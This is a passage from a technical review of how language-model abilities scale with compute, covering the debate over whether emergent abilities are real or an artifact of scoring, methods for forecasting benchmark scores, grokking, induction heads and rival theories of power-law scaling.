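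Estimates of the compute exponent agree much better than estimates of α and β, from which it is derived, because a low α tends to go with a high β and the two partly cancel. The disagreement over α and β therefore has fairly little effect on forecasts of reducible loss from compute, but it does affect advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Equal exponents imply that model size should grow as C^0.50, while Qin's imply C^0.61.

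Liu and Gore also question whether text is the scarce resource. In their theory, loss falls with the number of training steps, and more data helps mainly because it allows more steps. Once a data set is large and varied enough, repeating it should therefore work nearly as well as adding to it. Qin and colleagues instead found that repetition became less useful as fresh text became more plentiful. Experiments on much larger models would help settle the question.

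Even if the exponents are fixed, improving the coefficients can save a lot of compute. With a compute exponent of 1/6, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale reaches any given loss with 0.9^6, or 53%, of the compute. A method that raised the exponent would save far more. At 1/3 instead of 1/6, halving the reducible loss would take 8 times the compute instead of 64. Liu and Gore hope that such methods exist, but curves measured with current methods can't be used to predict when someone might find one.

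## Benchmark scores: abilities that appear suddenly with scale

A model's loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, but its scores on tasks users care about, such as adding numbers, answering exam questions or writing working programs, often improve much less evenly. On some benchmarks, increasingly large models do no better than guessing, and then a still larger one does far better. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps come from the models or from how the benchmarks are scored, and about how far ahead anyone can forecast them.

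### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples of emergent abilities from earlier work. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Many of the examples come from GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, LaMDA and PaLM. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few questions with answers, followed by a new question, and the models got no extra training for the task.

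| Task | Models | Training compute at which scores rose well above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 10^23 FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Gopher | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

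Flat scores can be badly misleading, as they were on the Word in Context benchmark. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Chinchilla also did no better than chance. Scores then jumped between a PaLM model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and one trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, without the design changes that OpenAI's researchers had proposed.

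Some techniques also work only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a math problem helped only models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved those with around 100 billion.

These scales vary between models. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expect better training data to reduce the compute needed. The jumps may be less sharp than they look, since the two PaLM models are about eight times apart in compute. Wei and colleagues call the jumps phase transitions, but benchmark scores alone cannot show that a model's internal workings changed abruptly.

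### The scoring argument

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

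| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The first improvement removes three wrong tokens per answer and adds 11 percentage points to the score, while the last removes fewer than one and adds 55. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that most of the progress came at the end.

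Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. A model with a true score of 0.1% has more than a one-in-three chance of getting nothing right on a test of 1,000 questions, so it may seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues combine this arithmetic with a scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token of the answer falls with model size N as (N/c)^(−a), where c and a are constants. The model then gets one token right with probability e^(−loss) and all n tokens right with probability e^(−n·loss). On a logarithmic axis for model size, a longer answer delays the rise in accuracy without making it steeper. The curve for ten tokens is the curve for one token shifted right by a factor of 10^(1/a). Most of the apparent suddenness comes from the long flat stretch before the rise.

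The formula also limits how much of a jump the scoring can explain. For accuracy to rise from 1% to 50%, the loss on the answer must fall by 85%. The reducible loss on ordinary text falls by only about a third with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the rise in accuracy would take at least a 40,000-fold increase. If accuracy rises that much with only a tenfold increase, the loss on the answer's tokens must be falling much faster than average. All-or-nothing scoring can hide the start of such a fall but cannot cause it. This does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who use the power law only as an illustration, but it leaves part of the jump unexplained.

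They tested the argument in three ways. They first asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the models improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^n predicts.

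The second test used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and no credit otherwise. The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use these two rules, since widely used rules would produce many of the jumps in any case. LaMDA provides more direct evidence, because on tasks where its multiple-choice scores had jumped, a continuous measure called the Brier score improved smoothly.

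Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only if every image in a set was classified correctly. These experiments show that the scoring method can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps reported in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

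Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps, because scores also jump on multiple-choice tasks, which do not require a long string of correct tokens. A model's answer to one question can flip when the right option narrowly overtakes the others, but an average over thousands of questions will jump only if many answers flip at about the same scale.

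### Jumps that survive a finer score

Regrading does not always remove the threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they compared the models' pretraining loss with their scores on 12 benchmarks.

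On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues suggest that these four are harder. Question format does not explain the difference, because a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start.

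To check for a scoring effect, the team regraded MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (lower is better), began to improve earlier, but that improvement is misleading. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve without any gain in accuracy, just because the model is less overconfident. In Du's experiments, the models did no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below the threshold. The smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores may partly have the same cause.

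Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, still appeared with continuous scores. Scoring therefore explains at most part of the jumps on these multiple-choice tests. The evidence on math is weaker because Du and colleagues did not regrade the word problems.

Du's results also help explain why the same ability appears at different amounts of compute in different model families. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore pass a threshold before a larger one trained on less. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to that mixture of text and that way of dividing it into tokens, so other developers cannot use it to predict when their own models will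 improve.

A finer score also cannot remove a threshold that matters in practice. A program with 99 correct lines and one wrong one may not run. Grading it line by line would reveal progress earlier, but a customer who needs a working program doesn't benefit until the last error is fixed. In such cases the all-or-nothing score measures what people want, and it jumps when models reach the practical threshold. The finer score is still useful as a warning that they are getting close.

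### Forecasting scores from loss

Researchers usually forecast a planned model's benchmark score in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from its size and training data, then convert that loss into a score with a second curve. This curve is often a sigmoid, because weak models score at chance and strong ones approach 100%.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) applies this method to multiple-choice benchmarks, using the loss on each task's answers instead of the loss on general text. The forecasts came within 3% of the true score on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and two other benchmarks, or less than two percentage points for a model that scores 60%. Errors were larger on three sets of science questions.

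The second step requires models that have already started to improve. If every model is near chance, a huge range of sigmoids fits the data. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from a math competition. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, using model size in place of loss. The curve predicted a score of almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

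Even when scores have left chance level, they may not follow a simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for tasks on which scores closely followed a simple function of the loss, such as

score = a·e^(c·loss) + b.

Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, did so. On the others, scores jumped, got worse as the models improved, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend.

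This figure comes from one study's models, and it measures how well a curve fits, not how large the forecasting errors would be. A task whose scores follow a regular S-curve could count among the failures. Some failures also disappeared in other experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the study that Lourie and colleagues re-examined but followed a clean trend in another that set up the test differently. Scores on a set of yes-or-no questions followed a clean trend in the first study but seemed to have none in the second, because the models there covered too narrow a range of loss.

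The choice of text for measuring loss also affects how models compare. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a conversational question-answering test. One collection looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. Du's tidy relationship between loss and scores came from models all trained on the same mixture of text, so a developer who changes the training data cannot assume that the relationship still holds.

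### Forecasting before scores start to rise

The hardest forecasts concern tasks on which every existing model is at chance. Snell and colleagues found that they could bring the rise forward by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. The more examples they used, the weaker the models that began to improve. They described each curve as

score = B + A·max(E − loss, 0),

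where B is the score at chance, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast the score then rises. They modeled E as k·(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. To forecast what would happen without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. Using only the 3-billion-parameter versions, they predicted when the 7-billion and 13-billion versions would begin to improve. Their predictions succeeded at up to 4.3 times the smaller models' training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice on two other benchmarks. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, predicting 4.3 times ahead gives about 11 months' warning, and predicting twice ahead gives about five.

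Their definition of success was generous because it allowed an error of 0.1 in the loss. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that increasing compute fivefold from 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.08. A forecast could therefore be wrong by almost all of that decrease and still count as a success, although many were much closer. The team also predicted that Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but nobody could test this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI forecasts that extended to 1,000 times as much compute, but these were for abilities that smaller models had already begun to show.

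Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast equally far ahead from models that were still close to zero. They made the questions easier until even weak models got some right. One kind of hint shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third combines the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution. The team then fitted a single curve to all the models at all levels of help:

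accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the sigmoid's lower and upper limits, F is the lowest score the curve allows, and the three β values are constants. Because the formula adds C and H, a given increase in help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. Jones had used a similar approach in Hex, forecasting results on large boards from results on small ones.

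The team tried this on GSM8K with Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Below 10^22 FLOP, every model scored 2% or less without hints. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP scored 25.9%, and the team predicted this to within 3 percentage points using the teacher and models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP barely improved the prediction. Across Delphi and several families of finished models, on three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

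These forecasts need more data than a single series of training runs. For most amounts of compute, the team averaged three models that differed only in their random starting values. Those values affect when a model gains an ability, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found. With only one model for each amount of compute, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs worked solutions, so it suits exam questions better than tasks nobody knows how to do. The main tests left out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero. A forecaster working in advance would not know which benchmarks to leave out, and would also want to avoid predicting improvements that never come.

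### Closer substitutes for the score

Another approach replaces general loss with a measure closer to the task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, record a model's predictions at each token as it reads a solution written by an expert or a stronger model. One of their 80 measures is how often the next token is among the model's five most likely choices. A model that cannot solve a problem alone may still assign high probability to the right steps when it reads them, so these measures can improve while the score is still at chance.

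The team tested this on the training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used roughly the first eighteenth of the run to forecast the model's final scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and their largest error was 6.9 points. The test followed one model through training, so it does not show that the method works across models of different sizes. It also included no difficult reasoning tasks.

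Developers who only want to choose between two designs may not need to forecast scores. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss. The better design is then the one that reaches a given loss with less compute. In their experiments, models with 4 million to 34 million parameters were enough to predict the loss of a model with 268 million.

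Such small models need very careful tuning. With only 4 combinations of training settings tried at each size, the researchers saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one but could not extrapolate it well, and with 256 it became accurate. Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations work well. About 8% came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Even well-tuned curves disagreed widely when the researchers extended them much further, because each implied a different minimum loss.

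Comparing loss doesn't work for choosing between sets of training data, because models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities. Patel's measures may help. The team used them to rank 25 collections of training text, based on tiny models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models they represented. The ranking correctly predicted which of two collections would give the larger model better benchmark scores more than 85% of the time. A developer would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy by testing small models on the benchmarks directly.

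## Inside a training run: sudden learning beneath a smooth loss curve

Comparing finished models shows which of them have a skill, but not when or how they acquired it. To find out, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Some skills appear within a small part of the run while the average loss falls smoothly. Several of these jumps also appear on continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain those.

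### Grokking

An extreme case comes from small networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained Transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of such equations. Their best-known example used division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, one more than 97. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers were related from the equations alone.

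The network answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the half it hadn't trained on, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million to get almost everything right. Power and colleagues called this late, sudden improvement "grokking". The loss on the unseen equations, a continuous measure, rose until about 100,000 steps and only then fell, so the delay was not an artifact of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

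The length of the delay depends on the amount of training data. With another table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, networks reached 100% accuracy with a range of training-set sizes. But when the training set was around 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point removed lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. At 45% per point, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the delay by 6.4. The delay grows smoothly as data is removed, but an experimenter who stopped every run after the same number of steps would seem to find a sharp minimum amount of data needed to learn the table.

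In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network between fitting its training data and generalizing. They trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. It quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on the training set, but took about 10,000 passes through that data to do the same on the other 70% of the table.

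The finished network adds by rotation. It converts each number a into an angle w·a, where w is a whole multiple of 360°/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two inputs using the identity

cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

along with the matching identity for sines. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

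With w equal to 360°/113, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network therefore used five multiples of w (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) as frequencies and added the scores. With equal weights, the correct answer gets 5 points and an answer that is off by one gets about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its accuracy.

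Because the team knew the algorithm, they could measure how far it had developed at every checkpoint. One measure was the loss when only the five frequencies remained, which shows how well the rotation method works alone. Another was the loss without them, which shows how much the network relies on memorized answers. Both changed continuously before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorized the training equations, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorized answers. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, then removed the memorized answers. The jump came during this last phase, when the rotation method was already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized answers had been noise that drowned out the general method.

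*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds three phases, but with different boundaries. Most of the rise in test accuracy comes in its second phase, while training loss is still falling. Weight decay alone drives the third phase, which is extremely slow and adds only the last bit of accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint, but Power's division example used no weight decay. Something else must have had a similar effect there, perhaps the noise from training on small random batches.

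Grokking therefore looks like a phase transition even on a continuous measure such as test loss, but the change inside the network is gradual. It is closer to a threshold effect, in which a steadily strengthening method overtakes the memorized answers. A forecaster with Nanda's measures could have anticipated the jump, but the team could define those measures only after reverse-engineering a network that had already learned the task.

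The delay also depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They trace it to the overall magnitude of a network's parameters. Networks with large parameters can fit the training data well, but only those in a middle range of magnitudes do well on new data. A network that starts outside that range can therefore fit its training set long before it generalizes.

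Grokking happens after a network has fitted its training data. Language models usually see most of their text only once, so they have much less chance to memorize it. Their sudden gains mostly appear while the training loss is still falling.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden gain in language models involves attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and all earlier ones, then collects information from them in proportion to their weights. These weights make up the head's attention pattern. Each layer has several heads, and later layers work with the results of earlier ones.

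An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains the word "attention", split into the tokens "atten" and "tion", and "atten" has just appeared again. The induction head puts most of its weight on the token that followed "atten" the first time, which makes the model more likely to predict "tion". It finds that token using a head in an earlier layer that has tagged each token with the one before it, so the model needs at least two layers to do this.

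*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that induction heads form within a narrow window of training. At the same time, models become much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The training loss has a bump in this window, the only place where its decline does not steadily slow down. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads in this way, have no bump.

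A bump in the average loss means that the change affects a large share of the text, and most skills are too narrow to cause one. If a skill helps with one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, acquiring it lowers the average loss by only 0.0002. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve.

A simpler experiment links the jump to the heads more closely. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small Transformers had to choose the right label for an item from examples in the same sequence. Each sequence contained two of five possible labels, and the model first learned to pick one of those two at random. Its loss then fell suddenly to nearly zero, just as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Blocking the first layer's direct route to the output lowered accuracy by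 only 0.01 percentage points, so the first layer was no longer producing the answers directly.

### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

The timing of a jump does not prove what caused it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues tested the cause directly in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. They studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten training runs per size. Each run had a different random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values. A full run took 143,000 steps, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps after the early part of training.

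Each test used a single prompt with one correct next token. In one, the prompt was a string of characters followed by the same string without its last character, which the model had to supply. In others, the model had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or identify which of two people in a sentence had received something. The researchers counted a skill as having emerged when the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

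By the end of training, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded in the copying test. Some of the smaller models never did. Among the models that succeeded, larger ones learned to copy earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between models of the same size.

The probability of the correct token stayed very low until just before the skill emerged, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is continuous, so the scoring method didn't create the jump. But the jump looks sharper on a single prompt than it would over a whole benchmark, because it came at somewhat different times for different prompts on the same task.

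The researchers then compared the checkpoint just after the jump with the one just before it. They ran the earlier model on the prompt but replaced one head's attention pattern with the later model's pattern, leaving the parameters unchanged. They did this for each head in turn and selected the 16 heads whose replacement patterns most raised the probability of the correct token. When they replaced all 16 patterns together, the earlier model did about as well as the later one. Replacing fewer patterns had less effect.

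The copying skill, for example, needed one head to attend to the previous token and another to attend to the token to copy. Before the jump, both heads spread their attention almost evenly. The experiment suggests that the earlier model already had most of what it needed to use the right information but could not yet locate it. But the experiment brought the skill forward by only about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the run, and it needed attention patterns from a model that already had the skill. The team also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, though the sets chosen for different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would have, so the choice was not arbitrary.

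Artificial tasks show why the right pattern can be hard to find. In one, a model saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on three of the first 16. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model found the right bits for another output. With eight relevant bits per output, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct bits, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000.

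In a second task, each new cell in a sequence depended on three neighboring cells from the previous state. With longer sequences, the loss stayed flat and then dropped instead of falling smoothly, although the rule was no more complicated. With 512 cells per state, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the same kind of nudge they began improving after about 100 steps.

Adding attention heads usually helped, possibly because each head searches for a pattern separately. MLP-Mixer, a different network design, learned the first task about ten times faster than a Transformer but did worse on the second. The compute at which a skill appears therefore depends on both the task and the network's design. Baherwani and colleagues studied only simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more sophisticated skills may develop differently.

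### Different seeds, different curves

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. If otherwise identical models can either learn a skill or miss it, a jump between two sizes may partly reflect luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues investigated this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) by training hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seeds.

In one task, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models failing almost completely and others doing well. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful cluster. By choosing the right seeds, the researchers could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same experiment.

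Suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful ones 95%, and that the chance of success rises steadily with model size.

| Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average rises steadily, while the most common result jumps when the chance of success passes 50%. A researcher with one run per size would probably see a jump too, though possibly at a smaller or larger size. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, the most common accuracy also rose sharply at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually.

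The odds of success changed abruptly at one point. No model with one or two layers learned to add the longer numbers, but some with three layers did very well. The researchers interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most models succeeded only at a size well above that, so someone who trained one model per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

The clusters remained when the team scored each answer by its highest loss on any one token, a continuous measure. They also appeared in a test on MMLU, the collection of exam questions. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the team started with existing Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained the models further on news articles mixed with exam questions.

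When 10% of this material was exam questions, the models with half a billion parameters scored either near 0% or at least 25%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the low-scoring group had failed even to answer in the required format. When more than 20% was exam questions, all 80 runs scored about 25% or better. Models with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with only 10%. Much of this jump therefore came from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question. The runs also formed clusters in their loss on the correct answers, whereas their pretraining losses had a single smooth peak.

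Developers of frontier models cannot afford hundreds of full-size runs. A forecaster can use repeated runs of small models to estimate the odds that a model learns a skill, but a developer's one large run may still fail to produce a skill that most runs would. Baherwani's results suggest that this risk shrinks for any given skill as models grow, though it may remain for skills that a model is barely able to learn.

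### How many jumps can form a power law

If models acquire skills suddenly, the smooth loss curve needs an explanation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers one. It assumes that prediction depends on many separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks; that models learn the most useful skills first; and that how often each skill is needed to predict text follows a power law.

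Number the skills from most to least common. The share of tokens that depends on skill k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1))/Z,

where α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill. Its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

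The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks. For large n, it is close to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1))/Z beyond n, which is n^(−α)/(αZ). So the reducible loss, L − a, falls as n^(−α), a power law in the number of skills learned.

For example, Z is about 10.6 when α = 0.1. The table gives the reducible loss as a percentage of its value before the model has learned any skills.

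| Skills learned | Reducible loss remaining | Further drop from the next skill (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.4 |
| 10 | 74.7% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 59.6% | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 0.0047 |
| 10,000 | 37.6% | 0.0004 |

After the first few skills, each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned cuts the total loss by about 20%. The model still learns each skill all at once, and the loss on that skill's tokens drops straight from b to a. But these drops soon become far too small to see in the total loss.

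Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned, n, is then proportional to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). They also assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. With D tokens, it learns every skill k for which D·p_k exceeds that number, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.1, a model learns about eight times as many skills from ten times the data.

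In principle, a forecaster could use this to predict when a model will acquire a skill. If one token in a million requires the skill and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the model should acquire it after about a billion tokens. But nobody has a reliable list of skills, their frequencies or the number of examples each one requires.

Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism works on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the total loss fell roughly as the theory predicts.

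The evidence from language is weaker. As Pythia models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. That fits the theory if most tokens depend on several skills, but it also fits gradual learning. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered in predicting them, and treated each group as a skill. The groups' sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, whereas the models' loss implied −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the match is rough at best. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn comes in separate pieces.

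The simple theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. The Chinchilla exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues fit fairly well, since a size exponent of 0.34 implies 0.25 for data and they measured 0.28. The corrected estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues do not fit, since the theory predicts 0.26 for data and they found 0.37.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible version in which the number of skills grows as N^γ. The exponent γ is at most 1 and measures how efficiently a design uses its parameters. A γ of about 0.6 would reconcile the theory with the corrected exponents. But unless someone measures γ independently, adjusting it to fit the data makes the theory harder to refute.

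### Rival explanations

Other theories produce power laws without assuming that skill frequencies follow one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) treats learning as a series of jumps over barriers. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, and high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones, the waiting times follow a power law. This theory explains the timing of the jumps by difficulty instead of frequency.

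Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, looked for scaling laws in data that contained no power law. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbor, and trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next point. All points had similar numbers of links, so no small group dominated the data.

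The reducible loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of about −0.75 for data and −1.03 for model size. Exponential curves fitted worse, with an average squared error 24 times as large for data and about 7 times as large for model size. A scaling law therefore does not require power-law data.

For data, this is not very surprising. A program that merely counted how often each point followed another would estimate the probabilities with an error that shrinks as 1/√D. The loss depends on the square of that error, so it would fall as 1/D, which is a power law. The exponents for language are much closer to zero, which does need explaining, and the frequencies of words or skills may still be the reason. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on increasingly simplified versions of language, the data exponent stayed near −0.5, but the exponent for model size changed steadily.

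In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) propose that the power law comes from attention itself. An attention head calculates a score for each token and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. To put nearly all the weight on one token, the head must score it much higher than the others. The head can sharpen its weights by scaling up all its scores, but the benefit diminishes as the scores grow.

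Let β be the typical size of the scores. Once β is large, the head makes serious errors only when the two best candidates are nearly tied. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss they cause. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to β, which scales as 1/β². Therefore β³ grows in proportion to training time t, so β grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

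In Pythia models, the scores of some attention heads grew at roughly this rate late in training, and the loss fell with an exponent close to −1/3. The output layer also uses softmax, but its scores did not grow at that rate, which suggests that attention is the bottleneck. This theory explains how loss changes with the length of training, but not with model size. It attributes the whole curve to one gradual process, without assuming separate skills.

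Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, with heads forming their patterns suddenly and then sharpening them slowly. An experiment could separate their effects by changing how quickly skill frequencies fall off in the training data. The exponent should change if skill frequencies set it, and stay near −1/3 if the sharpening of attention does.

### The order in which skills appear

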